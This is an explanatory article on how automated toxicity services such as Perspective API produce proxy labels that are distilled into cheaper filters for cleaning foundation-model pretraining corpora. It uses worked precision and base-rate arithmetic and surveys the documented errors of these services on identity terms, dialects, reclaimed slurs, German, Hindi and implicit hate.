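# Chains of Automated Proxy Labels in Training-Data Safety Filtering

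## What a chain of proxy labels is

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses, such as chatbots or image generation. The first and largest stage of training, pretraining, uses a very large body of text or images called a pretraining corpus, much of it copied from the public web. Raw web data contains pornography, slurs and threats, and developers who do not want a model to reproduce such material often remove some of it before training starts. They do this with a classifier, a program that labels each item, and their pipeline drops the items it flags.

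A classifier learns from labelled examples. The labels can come from people or from another automated system, such as a commercial moderation service or a large language model. A label that an automated system produces in place of a human judgement is a proxy label. A chain forms when a filter is trained on proxy labels, the filter selects data for a corpus, and a model is trained on that corpus. An error in the proxy labels can then affect the model without any person having looked at it.

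### Why a cheaper filter does the work

Web-scale training corpora are too large for people to label by hand. Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), an open corpus drawn from the web archive Common Crawl, holds 23.6 billion documents. A person who judged one every ten seconds, 2,000 hours a year, would need about 33,000 years. Even far smaller collections are too large for manual labelling. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of toxic output from language models, used an automated service because it had at least 80 gigabytes of text to score.

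The service was Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and is closing at the end of 2026. A program sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. According to its guide, the service is free and Jigsaw will raise the usage quota on request, so a developer could in principle send it an entire corpus.

Scoring a whole pretraining corpus with Perspective API is hard. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, give a response time of 100 milliseconds and a peak load of 500 million requests a day across all users. At that speed, scoring the documents in Essential AI's corpus one after another would take 75 years, and scoring them in parallel would take requests equal to the service's entire peak traffic for 47 days. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building pretraining corpora, gives low rate limits as the reason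 for not scoring Common Crawl with Perspective.

Where the labeller charges for its work, price settles the matter sooner. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, wanted to keep only web text at elementary-school level, and estimated that labelling their whole source corpus with Google's Gemini Flash model would cost about 46 million dollars. They labelled a subset and trained small classifiers on it. (Theirs is a filter for school level, not for safety, but the bill would look the same.)

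Running an open model on one's own machines avoids quotas and usage fees, but it still takes computing time. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports that the language model Llama 3.1 took 205 minutes to label 100,000 texts for toxicity, while a small classifier trained on its labels took 5 minutes on the same graphics processor. Essential AI had a large model label a sample of 104.6 million documents by topic and quality, less than half a percent of the corpus, and trained a small model on those labels. The small model ran 50 times faster but still needed about 90,000 GPU-hours for the full corpus. Simpler classifiers need even less computing. For 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), *MiniCPM4* (2025) puts a filter based on a language model at roughly 6,000 GPU-hours, while fastText, a very light text classifier, finishes in under 1,000 hours on a server with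 80 ordinary processors and no GPU.

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of copying knowledge distillation: a large "teacher" model supplies labels, and a small "student" model learns to reproduce them. The student can outperform the teacher on some measures. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes distilling an 8-billion-parameter safety model into a range of small ones for screening live chatbot requests. One student classifies a request in about 24 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while models like the teacher take seconds. Another wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless prompts, compared with the teacher's 4.8%, though the teacher did better on a clean reference set.

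A provider's terms of use may also limit bulk scoring, which favours a local filter, but they may restrict what a customer can train on the scores, which could make such a filter harder to build. Google's general API terms cover Perspective. Perspective's guide recommends using the service to support human moderators, never to replace them, so a chain that ends in automatic deletion departs from that advice.

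### Four steps, and one page that goes through them

Four letters are enough to describe a chain:

Y → A → B → M

Y is the human judgement of whether an item is harmful. It presupposes a construct, an explicit definition of the quality being judged, such as toxicity, hate speech or pornography. People have recorded Y for a comparatively tiny number of items. For the rest of the web, Y is what careful readers would decide if asked. A is the first labeller, the automated system that supplies the proxy labels. B is the second filter, a classifier that needs less compute than A, which a developer trains or tunes on A's output and runs over the whole corpus. M is the foundation model that trains on what B lets through.

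As an invented example, a page from a city clinic explains how chlamydia spreads, how to put on a condom and when to get a test, and it names body parts plainly. The developer wants to remove pornography. Any careful reader given a definition of pornography would call the page harmless, so Y is "harmless".

The developer samples 500,000 pages from a corpus of ten billion and sends them to A. The sample includes the clinic's page, which A gives a score of 0.83 for sexual content. The developer treats everything above 0.5 as harmful, so the page enters B's training set wrongly labeled as harmful.

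If A's score for the clinic's page was an isolated error, one bad label among half a million will probably have no effect on B. But if A scores sexual-health writing too high in general, the sample contains hundreds of pages with the same mistake, and B learns from them that anatomical words next to the word "sex" predict "harmful". When the developer then runs B over all ten billion pages, B discards the clinic's page and a great many similar pages that A never scored.

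M therefore trains on a corpus with less pornography than the web contains, but also less plain medical writing about sex. Whether the loss of medical writing affects M's answers depends on how many medical pages remain and on what M learns from textbooks and other sources.

B is a crude copy of A, so it may also keep a page that A flagged or flag one that A would have passed. Arnett and colleagues name both stages as possible sources of over-sensitivity in their pipeline for historical texts. People scored 15 passages by hand, and the team used those scores to choose a language model and refine its instructions. Llama 3.1 then labelled two million passages, and the team used about 640,000 of these to train the small filter, Celadon. The team set lenient cut-offs because each stage could give a text an undeserved score.

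B can also belong to a chain without being trained on A's labels. A developer may build B from other material and then adjust its cut-off until its labels match A's on a sample, so A's labels still determine which pages are removed.

### Three arrangements that look alike

A statement that developers "used Perspective" to clean a corpus can describe quite different things.

In direct filtering, the commercial service scores the documents, so the chain is Y → A → M, with no B. Arnett and colleagues give two examples. DeepMind filtered the training data of its model Gopher with Google SafeSearch, and Google used a fixed version of Perspective to tag text by toxicity in part of the data for PaLM 2. Both developers belong to the company that owns the services, so the public quota presumably did not limit them.

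A chain puts a second filter between the service and the corpus. For example, the developers of InternLM2, a Chinese language model, used Perspective's output to build their pornography filter.

A shared-ancestry filter does not use the Perspective service. Jigsaw has published large sets of comments labeled by human raters, and anyone can train a classifier on them (Y → B → M). *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus of three trillion tokens, is a clear example. Its developers trained two fastText classifiers on Jigsaw's Toxic Comments data, one for "hate" and one for "NSFW" (sexual or otherwise unsuitable) text. Such a filter can inherit the raters' habits but not errors that arose inside Perspective's own model, and later changes to Perspective's scores do not affect it. An auditor who mistakes such a filter for a chain will look for the cause of a distortion in Perspective, which had no part in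 it.

Some filters are hard to classify as either shared-ancestry filters or chains. *Data, Data Everywhere* describes a toxicity classifier trained on 320,000 of Jigsaw's human-labelled examples, which makes it a shared-ancestry filter. But the stated aim was to match Perspective's performance, and success was measured by correlation with Perspective's scores on 50,000 web documents. The classification holds if that correlation was only reported, but if it was used to choose between versions of the classifier or to choose a cut-off, the filter was part of a chain, because Perspective's output helped shape it.

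Confusing the arrangements also makes them harder to count. The best figures on reliance on Perspective come from Hartmann and colleagues, who searched three bibliographic databases and retrieved the full text of 397 papers. One author classified each paper from the passages that mention Perspective, reading the whole paper when those were unclear. After adding a dozen papers found by following citations, the team had 241 that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 use it as a baseline for comparison with other detectors, 61 use it to evaluate language models, 50 use it to measure online discourse, and 18 critique it. The remaining 29, or 12%, fall under pretraining filtering. Most of the excluded papers used Jigsaw's published data without calling the service, so the review, at least in principle, excludes shared-ancestry work.

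The review does not separate direct filtering from chains, so its figure of 29 is not a count of either. The category is also broader than its name suggests. In the review's data archive, it includes AustroTox, a set of about 2,000 Austrian German texts for research on offensive language, which nobody would pretrain a foundation model on. A survey of published papers also misses any company that filters with Perspective without writing about it, and any chain that starts from a different first labeller.

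### Counting a filter's mistakes

Most classifiers return a score, typically between 0 and 1, and the user chooses a threshold above which to treat an item as harmful. Perspective's users have chosen very different thresholds. *RealToxicityPrompts* counts a text as toxic above 0.5. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), an experiment on Hindi social-media posts, uses 0.2, because toxic posts are rare and the aim was to catch as many as possible. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) requires more than 0.9 on Perspective's separate scale for severe toxicity, and acknowledges that this undercounts toxic comments.

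Once a threshold is set, every item falls into one of four cells. The counts below are invented examples for a filter that processes a million pages.

| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 27,800 | 972,200 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are truly harmful, here 10,000 in a million, or 1%. Recall is the share of truly harmful items that the filter flags, 8,000 of 10,000, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 19,800 of 990,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, 8,000 of 27,800, or 29%.

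That last figure surprises people. A filter that wrongly flags only one harmless page in fifty is nonetheless wrong about seven in ten of the pages it removes, since harmless pages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. With base rate p, recall r and false positive rate f,

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

If the base rate rises to 10% and nothing else changes, precision rises to 82%. Precision measured on a test set with many harmful examples is therefore a poor estimate of precision on the open web. Lowering the threshold generally raises both recall and the false positive rate, so a developer who wants to miss less harmful text has to discard more harmless text.

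Precision this low does occur in practice. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a project on shaping a model's values during pretraining, ran a published safety classifier over a web corpus. The classifier gave 4.7% of the documents harmful scores (3 or more on a scale from 0 to 5). A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then re-scored 975 documents from the top category. It confirmed 2.7% as severe and judged 61% benign. Typical false alarms were domain-registration records, chemical safety data sheets and source code. The remaining 36% fell between the extremes, so some of those documents may well deserve a flag. Claude Opus 4.6 is also an automated labeler, so its scores are a better proxy for Y, not Y itself.

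The same caution applies to any accuracy figure for a second filter. The definitions above take Y as the truth, but a developer with many of A's labels and almost no human ones will usually test B against A. Arnett and colleagues tested Celadon on about 133,000 held-out passages labeled by Llama 3.1 and found precision between 0.82 and 0.99 across its five categories of harm. Those figures measure how well Celadon reproduces Llama's labels. If a filter flags the clinic's page, as A did, this kind of test counts the flag as correct.

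## How a commercial toxicity score is produced

A second filter trained on Perspective's scores inherits the choices Jigsaw made in producing them. Perspective is also the commercial service that outsiders can examine most closely, because Jigsaw published datasets, papers and partial documentation. Hartmann and colleagues warn that Perspective receives so much criticism partly because of this openness, since nobody can inspect closed competitors in the same way.

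### From a definition to a label

Jigsaw's public description of the service, *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The part about leaving goes back to the project's origins. Rieder and Skop (2021) recount in *The fabrics of machine moderation* that the project grew out of a meeting with women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. Jigsaw also cited a survey in which 27% of American internet users had chosen not to post something after seeing someone harassed.

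This definition of toxicity concerns whether text makes other people leave a conversation. A page on a clinic's website is not part of a conversation, so applying the definition to a pretraining corpus stretches it. The effect is disputed even in real discussions. Hartmann and colleagues point to an experiment in which removing toxic content from social-media feeds reduced the time users spent there, the opposite of what the definition would predict.

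The people who labelled the training data were given a different definition of a toxic comment, one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". The public definition requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave. Under the labelling instructions either is enough, and the comment need only be "somewhat likely" to make someone leave. For example, "Nonsense, read the article again" is rude but would hardly make anyone leave, while a courteous paragraph arguing that women should not vote might. Neither clearly meets the public definition, but a rater following the instructions could mark both as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the model learned from labels that do not match the definition its users read. "Otherwise" could imply that rudeness is itself a way of driving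 people out, which would narrow the gap, but a rater who has already found a comment rude has little reason to check whether it would make anyone leave.

According to Rieder and Skop, Jigsaw hired workers through Crowdflower, a platform for small paid tasks, and tested them on comments with known answers. At least ten workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. They also marked whether the comment was profane, sexually explicit, insulting, threatening or an attack on someone's identity, and Jigsaw used these answers to build a separate score for each category. Jigsaw then merged each comment's ratings into a single label.

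Merging raters' judgements hides how much they disagreed. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that tuning a classifier to one person's judgements improved accuracy by 86%, while tuning it to a demographic group improved it by 22%. Much of the disagreement is apparently between individuals, so for many comments there is no single judgement of toxicity for a score to approximate. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reported that when Jigsaw released individual ratings for one of its datasets, it suggested that weighting raters by expertise or background could improve accuracy, but left this to future work.

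Most of the known training text is online comments. Jigsaw's *Research* page lists about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and about two million from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. The New York Times shared 16 million comments along with its moderators' decisions, but Jigsaw used these for a separate set of scores, such as "likely to reject".

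Jigsaw labelled some training examples without using raters. To stop the model from treating words like "gay" as toxic in themselves, it added published Wikipedia articles containing such words and labelled them non-toxic, reasoning that Wikipedia's editors had already checked them. This is sensible, but it assumes an article is non-toxic because of where it was published.

### The model behind the score

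Early work on the project treated a comment as an unordered collection of words. By the time Rieder and Skop studied the service, it represented each word as a list of numbers that partly captures its meaning, and fed these lists in order to a neural network that Jigsaw had trained to predict the raters' labels.

*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the successor, which uses an architecture called Charformer. Charformer has no fixed vocabulary and reads raw bytes, the units in which a computer stores characters, so emojis and deliberate misspellings such as "1d1ot" cause less trouble. At each position, the model forms candidate blocks of one to four bytes, gives each block a weight, and blends them, which lets it learn its own word fragments. It then averages neighbouring fragments to shorten the sequence, passes the result through 28 layers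 that relate the fragments to one another, and produces a number between 0 and 1.

Jigsaw trained this model in two stages. In the first, the model learned to fill in missing stretches of text. Half of that text came from a multilingual web crawl and half from a private collection of 4.6 billion comments and messages, some of which clients had sent to Perspective for scoring. In the second stage, the model learned to recognize toxicity from 38 million human-labeled records, which also came from client traffic. These records were predominantly in English and included translations into other languages. Web pages therefore helped the model learn language in general, but it learned to recognize toxicity from client submissions, which were presumably mostly comments.

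The model that produced a given score depends on the language and the date. In December 2021, Jigsaw began using Charformer for ten new languages. English and the other existing languages stayed on older models, and Jigsaw planned to move them over later. On its research page, Jigsaw now describes Charformer simply as the model used in Perspective.

### A possible chain inside the service

If Jigsaw trained a production model on the output of a larger one, then a developer who trains a filter on Perspective's scores is making a copy of a copy:

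Y → teacher → A → B → M

Charformer does not seem to have been trained on another model's labels. Lees and colleagues state that human annotators supplied all the toxicity labels in its training data, and they mention no teacher model. The older English models probably were trained on a teacher's labels. In *Lost in Distillation* (2022), Chvasta, Lees and colleagues, all at Jigsaw, describe distillation as a method "that we used to improve the performance of our models". Their student model is a convolutional neural network (CNN), a fast type of model that detects patterns in short runs of words. CNNs were among Jigsaw's candidates for production before Charformer, but the researchers do not state that this particular student was ever used in the public service.

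Their experiment shows how such a model is made and what it loses. Jigsaw trained the teacher, a version of the language model BERT, on 1.5 billion English comments and then on several million with human labels. The teacher then scored another 28 million comments. The student learned from these and from the teacher's human-labeled comments, 36.5 million examples in all, so a machine produced about three-quarters of its labels.

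The team compared the two models by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic text higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On test comments from Civil Comments, which resembled the training data, the student did slightly better than the teacher. On HateCheck, a set of short sentences that researchers wrote to expose specific weaknesses, AUC fell from 0.831 for the teacher to 0.664 for the student. The student did worse in 22 of the 29 categories. Some of the largest gaps were on harmless sentences that negate a negative term, words with swapped letters, and implied hate.

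Another test is directly relevant to over-filtering because half of it consists of machine-written sentences that Perspective had scored above 0.75 but human raters had called harmless. The teacher scored only 0.635 on this test, and the distilled CNNs scored 11 to 15 points below their teachers, a loss that did not appear on the ordinary test set.

### What the service reads of a web page

Perspective scores a text without information about the speaker, the audience or anything that came before, so a passage from a court judgment that quotes a death threat is likely to score much as the threat would. A study on Jigsaw's research page found that seeing the previous comment changed a significant share of human judgements, making some comments seem more toxic and others less. Giving classifiers the same context did not improve them.

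The service also ignored most of any long text. Talas and Hutchings (2023) found this in *Hacker's Paradise*, a study of music on a cybercrime forum. They scored 1,888 posts containing song lyrics and had two people label 120 of the lower-scoring ones. One post full of swearing scored only 0.18. It opened with a few harmless lines of commentary, and when Talas and Hutchings deleted them, the score rose to 0.63.

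Talas and Hutchings then put harmless filler of various lengths in front of all the sample posts. Scores fell as the filler got longer, and once it reached 501 characters, every post received the same score. Even 501 blank spaces had this effect. Perspective accepted requests of up to 20 kilobytes, and its response marked the score as covering the whole text, so users had no sign that some of the text had been ignored. Talas and Hutchings found no public mention of the limit and reported it to the Perspective team as a bug.

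The model's architecture may explain the cut-off at 501 characters. Lees and colleagues trained Charformer on inputs of at most 512 bytes, and a character of plain English text takes one byte. The distilled CNN accepted 1,536 word fragments. The cut-off fits Charformer much better, which would suggest that English had moved to the new model by 2023. If so, the limit would be fewer characters in scripts such as Arabic or Chinese, where each character takes two or three bytes. None of this is confirmed.

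The limit often matters little for song lyrics, since the mood of a song tends to stay the same. It matters more for web pages. In English, 501 characters is roughly 85 words, which on many pages covers a menu, a title and perhaps a cookie notice. The clinic's page might get a low score because the service read only the start of the page, where the opening hours are listed. A page with a polite introduction and a long stretch of abuse below it would pass for the same reason.

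A developer can split each page into short passages and score them separately, but then needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose the developer flags a page if any of its passages is flagged, each page has twelve passages, and the service wrongly flags 2% of harmless passages. If the errors were independent, this rule would wrongly flag about 22% of harmless pages (1 − 0.98¹²). Errors on the same page tend to occur together, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 2%.

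### What a score of 0.9 means

A sample response in Google's *Get started with Perspective API* gives a comment a toxicity score of 0.9. Rieder and Skop report that Jigsaw describes the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. The score does not measure severity, so a threat scored 0.7 may be far worse than an insult scored 0.9.

Hartmann and colleagues, citing Jigsaw's documentation from 2017, report that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. The claim rests on that one document, and later models may have differed. If it holds, a score describes how likely a text is to be toxic in a collection with that same balance, which hardly any real corpus has.

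Converting the score to another base rate takes one step. In a balanced set the odds before scoring are 1 to 1, so a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the text is toxic. In a corpus with a base rate of 1% the odds before scoring are 1 to 99. Multiplying the two gives 9 to 99, a probability of 9 in 108, or about 8%. In general, for a score s and a base rate p,

probability = sp / (sp + (1 − s)(1 − p))

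| Score | Base rate 50% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 21% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 92% | 50% | 9% |

These figures apply to a text with exactly the given score. A filter that flags everything above 0.9 would have higher precision, because some of the texts it flags score 0.95 or 0.99.

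The calculation assumes that the scores are calibrated on the balanced set, meaning that nine in ten texts there with a score near 0.9 are toxic. It also assumes that toxic and harmless web pages score the way toxic and harmless comments did in that set. Either assumption could be wrong, because neural classifiers are often overconfident and harmless web text includes plenty of material, such as medical pages and legal records, that rarely appears in comment sections. The 8% is best taken as an illustration of how far a base rate can move a score.

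Hartmann and colleagues argue that the score does not correspond to agreement among annotators. They therefore reject a reading that Jigsaw's description suggests, in which 0.9 means that nine in ten readers would call the text toxic. On that reading, the score would be the same in any corpus, and the conversion would not apply.

Sources differ on which threshold to apply to Perspective scores. Talas and Hutchings found no guidance from Perspective and concluded from their own labels that 0.5 might suit song lyrics. Hartmann and colleagues write that guidance existed, but that the recommended thresholds had been tested only on particular collections and tasks. A user in a GitHub discussion of another toxicity model says Perspective recommends 0.7 or more for social scientists. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual range as 0.5 to 0.7, and Coral's *Toxic Comments*,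 the guide to a commenting system for news sites, gives the default as 0.8.

Those values may work well for a moderator who will look at each flagged comment, but they are riskier as a source of proxy labels. On the assumptions above, a page that scores 0.8 in a corpus with a 1% base rate has about a 4% chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.5 is no more likely to be toxic than a random page. A page is as likely to be toxic as not when it scores 1 − p, here 0.99. A developer who labels everything above 0.5 as harmful will train the second filter on many harmless pages marked as harmful.

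### What OpenAI's and Google's other services return

OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which is also free, has no toxicity score. It uses thirteen fixed categories, including subcategories, to cover harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and instructions for wrongdoing. For each category it returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag. A developer who uses the flags leaves the choice of threshold to OpenAI. Mere rudeness has no category. A filter trained on these labels would therefore learn a different construct from one trained on Perspective's, even if both developers called theirs a toxicity filter.

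Google uses the name SafeSearch for both a filter on its search results and an image-labelling feature of its Cloud Vision service. The image feature rates a picture in five categories: adult, spoof, medical, violence and "racy". Each rating is one of five verbal levels from "very unlikely" to "very likely" (or "unknown") rather than a number, so a developer can choose among a handful of thresholds at most and cannot do the base-rate conversion from the output alone. A developer could use the separate medical rating to keep an anatomical drawing that also rates high for adult content, which a single toxicity score would not make possible.

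## Which texts toxicity services misjudge

Toxicity services flag harmless text more often when it is about certain groups or written in certain dialects or languages. They also miss much of the hateful text that contains no slurs or threats. A second filter trained on their scores can reproduce both kinds of error. Most of the measurements below use scores that researchers collected between 2017 and 2024, and the services may have changed since. The exception is a 2026 dialect audit, which tested OpenAI's current moderation endpoint.

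### Words that name a group

Jigsaw itself reported the best-known error. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) found that early classifiers trained on Wikipedia talk-page comments gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. They traced the error to the training data, where "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 10% of the comments were toxic, so these figures imply that more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, and a model that labeled every such comment toxic would have been right more often than not on that data.

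The team applied the remedy already described by adding 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages, chosen so that comments containing each identity term were toxic no more often than other comments of similar length. They then tested the model on 77,000 sentences built from templates such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything", half of them toxic. They measured the gap between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate, and added up the gaps. The total fell by 29%, which left most of the unevenness in place. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages raised the total by 5%, so the improvement came from the choice of passages, not the extra data. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. The team tested the remedy on a research model, not on the live service.

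Google and Jigsaw kept publishing on the problem. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) reported that toxicity classifiers called "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) introduced a large test set of real comments in which raters had marked references to identity. Jigsaw also ran a public competition on the error. In their 2026 review of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues call such competitions rare among commercial providers.

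Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) found that the error persisted in 2024. For *Lost in Moderation*, an earlier study with the same lead author as the review, they sent over five million queries between March and August of that year to five commercial services: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and the text moderation in Google's Natural Language API. One experiment used pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they named a minority or the corresponding majority. About 25,700 pairs came from Jigsaw's templates and 9,200 from real posts. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts, enough to push many harmless sentences over a threshold of 0.5. Terms for LGBTQ people raised scores in all five services, while terms for Latino people mostly lowered them slightly. OpenAI's endpoint showed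 the smallest differences overall.

The team also sorted a sample of the false positives by hand. Neutral statements that merely named a group made up 6% of Perspective's false positives, compared with 15% to 27% for the other four services. These are shares of each service's false positives, not error rates, but they are consistent with Jigsaw's years of work on the problem having had some effect. Google's text moderation did worst, flagging 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, of which 200 were hateful and 200 harmless.

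### Dialects

African-American English is a dialect common among, but not limited to, Black Americans. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used Perspective to score pairs of phrases with the same meaning for toxicity. "I saw him yesterday" scored 0.06, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of the dialect understand as harmless, scored 0.95.

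In December 2018, Sap and colleagues also scored collections of tweets and compared the scores with an estimate of how likely each tweet was to be in the dialect. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.45 in two collections made for research on abusive language, but only 0.06 in a random sample of ordinary tweets. In another sample, the correlation between the scores and users' self-reported race was 0.04. The effect therefore looks much weaker in everyday text than in the phrase pairs, although the correlation can be small even when there is a large gap among the few tweets that score high. None of these correlations shows that the high-scoring tweets were harmless, and Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

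The same paper's widely repeated result, that tweets in African-American English are twice as likely to be labeled "offensive", comes from classifiers the team trained on the two research collections, not from Perspective. One classifier wrongly labeled 46% of inoffensive tweets in African-American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets, so the problem was common in the field's data. The evidence of bias in Perspective itself is old, and Hartmann and colleagues still cited papers from 2019 and 2021 for it in their 2026 review.

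OpenAI's current endpoint errs in the opposite direction. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) audited safety filters that screen a user's prompt before a text-to-image model draws the picture. They took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in standard American English and had a language model rewrite each one in five dialects. As a control, they added random typos to the standard prompts until a numerical measure of similarity showed that they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did.

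| Variety of English | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged, typos instead of dialect | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 30.0% | – | 0.2% |
| African-American | 26.9% | 28.9% | 0.1% |
| Chicano | 28.2% | 29.7% | 0.2% |
| Singaporean | 28.5% | 29.6% | 0.3% |
| Indian | 29.8% | 29.7% | 0.2% |
| Jamaican | 25.4% | 27.2% | 0.2% |

The endpoint caught fewer harmful prompts in every dialect, though the difference for Indian English could be due to chance. Its false positive rate hardly changed. Typos alone account for over a third of the drop for African-American English and more than half of the drop for Jamaican English, so part of the effect is a general weakness with unfamiliar spelling. Recall also fell outside English, from 31.9% in standard German to 24.1% in Bavarian, and from 27.7% in standard Arabic to 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic.

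NSFW-T, an open filter in the same audit, behaved quite differently. It wrongly flagged 16% of harmless prompts in standard English, 32% in African-American English and 44% in Chicano English, but only 8% in Jamaican English. A developer therefore cannot assume that a first labeller will over-flag dialect, or that it will wrongly flag different dialects at similar rates.

The test used image requests rather than web pages, and no native speakers checked the rewritten prompts. Dialect also accounts for only a small part of the endpoint's errors on this test, since the endpoint missed 70% of the harmful prompts even in standard English. Some of those misses probably reflect different definitions of harm, because the benchmark's 14 risk categories may not match OpenAI's.

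### Reclaimed slurs and friendly insults

Some groups use words among themselves that would be abusive from an outsider. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) draws on linguistic research into "mock impoliteness", in which LGBTQ people trade insults to cope with hostility. A tool that ignores this function can mistake expressions of solidarity for abuse. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the study showed that Perspective systematically over-flagged LGBTQ speech.

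Röttger and colleagues got more mixed results in 2021 with HateCheck, the set of short test sentences that Jigsaw later used on its distilled models. Perspective had fewer weaknesses than the academic models they tested and showed no systematic bias against particular groups. It still performed very poorly on reclaimed slurs, negation and counter-speech (replies that quote or describe hatred to oppose it).

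The 2024 audit retested part of this. Among the false positives the team sorted by hand, counter-speech made up 9% of Perspective's and 6% of OpenAI's. Reclaimed language made up 10% of OpenAI's and none of Perspective's, but 23% of Perspective's fell under a separate category for slurs. The two categories may be hard to separate, because a reader who sees only the text often cannot tell whether a slur is reclaimed.

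Perspective has the same difficulty because it gets no information about the speaker. It gives identical messages from a friend and a harasser the same score, so any threshold will misjudge one of them. More training data of the same kind cannot fix this.

### German and Hindi

Nogara and colleagues found that Perspective rated German as more toxic than other languages. They scored 2.7 million random tweets from eleven European countries in September 2022. The median score was 0.075 in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, and 0.023 in the other countries. To test whether German speakers were just ruder online, the team machine-translated tweets about COVID-19 vaccines in late 2023. The German originals had a median score of 0.132, and their English translations 0.012.

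Two checks suggest that the gap does not come from machine translation alone softening insults. Italian tweets kept nearly the same scores when the team translated them into English, and Italian tweets translated into German gave results similar to the first comparison. In addition, more than 10% of the German scores matched one of just ten values to eight decimal places, which suggests a fault in the model rather than a property of German conversation. The team checked whether umlauts or particular words were the cause and found no evidence that they were.

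The gap between German and English scores matters most near a threshold. In a sample of 10,000 vaccine tweets, a moderator who removed everything scoring above 0.7 would have removed about ten times more tweets in German than in English translation. The team also reports a correlation of 0.9 between a tweet's German score and the gap between its two scores. This correlation is less informative than it looks because most English scores were close to zero, so the gap is nearly the German score itself.

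The most relevant test for a pretraining corpus used summaries of about 12,000 Wikipedia pages that exist in both languages. The German versions again scored higher and showed the same peaks, which were absent from summaries in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. But nearly all the Wikipedia scores were low, so at ordinary thresholds the bias would remove little encyclopaedic text, though it would matter more for forums and blogs.

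Perspective made the opposite error in Hindi. Ghosh and colleagues reported in 2021 that it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. A filter trained on such scores would let the Hindi insult through. The comparison covers only one word, so it is weak evidence of how often Perspective missed Hindi abuse in general. The 2026 review repeats the German and Hindi findings without new measurements.

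### Hatred without hateful words

Implicit hate speech demeans a group without slurs, threats or swearing. A standard test set includes the claim that the amount of melanin in people's skin correlates with their worth. The claim names no group and contains no offensive word.

The 2024 audit by Hartmann and colleagues compared the five services on four test sets. The hatred is mainly implicit in ToxiGen, which consists largely of machine-written sentences, and in SBIC, which consists of real posts that express stereotypes. It is explicit in Civil Comments, which contains long comments from news sites, and in HateXplain, which contains short posts. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmless texts that the service flagged, followed by the percentage of hateful texts that it missed.

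| Service | ToxiGen (implicit) | SBIC (implicit) | Civil Comments (explicit) | HateXplain (explicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 1 / 75 | 22 / 55 | 3 / 21 | 42 / 21 |
| OpenAI | 6 / 33 | 9 / 53 | 17 / 26 | 41 / 9 |
| Amazon | 7 / 52 | 13 / 25 | 8 / 8 | 44 / 20 |
| Microsoft | 16 / 64 | 32 / 42 | 20 / 28 | 61 / 10 |
| Google | 39 / 36 | 50 / 22 | 58 / 2 | 77 / 4 |

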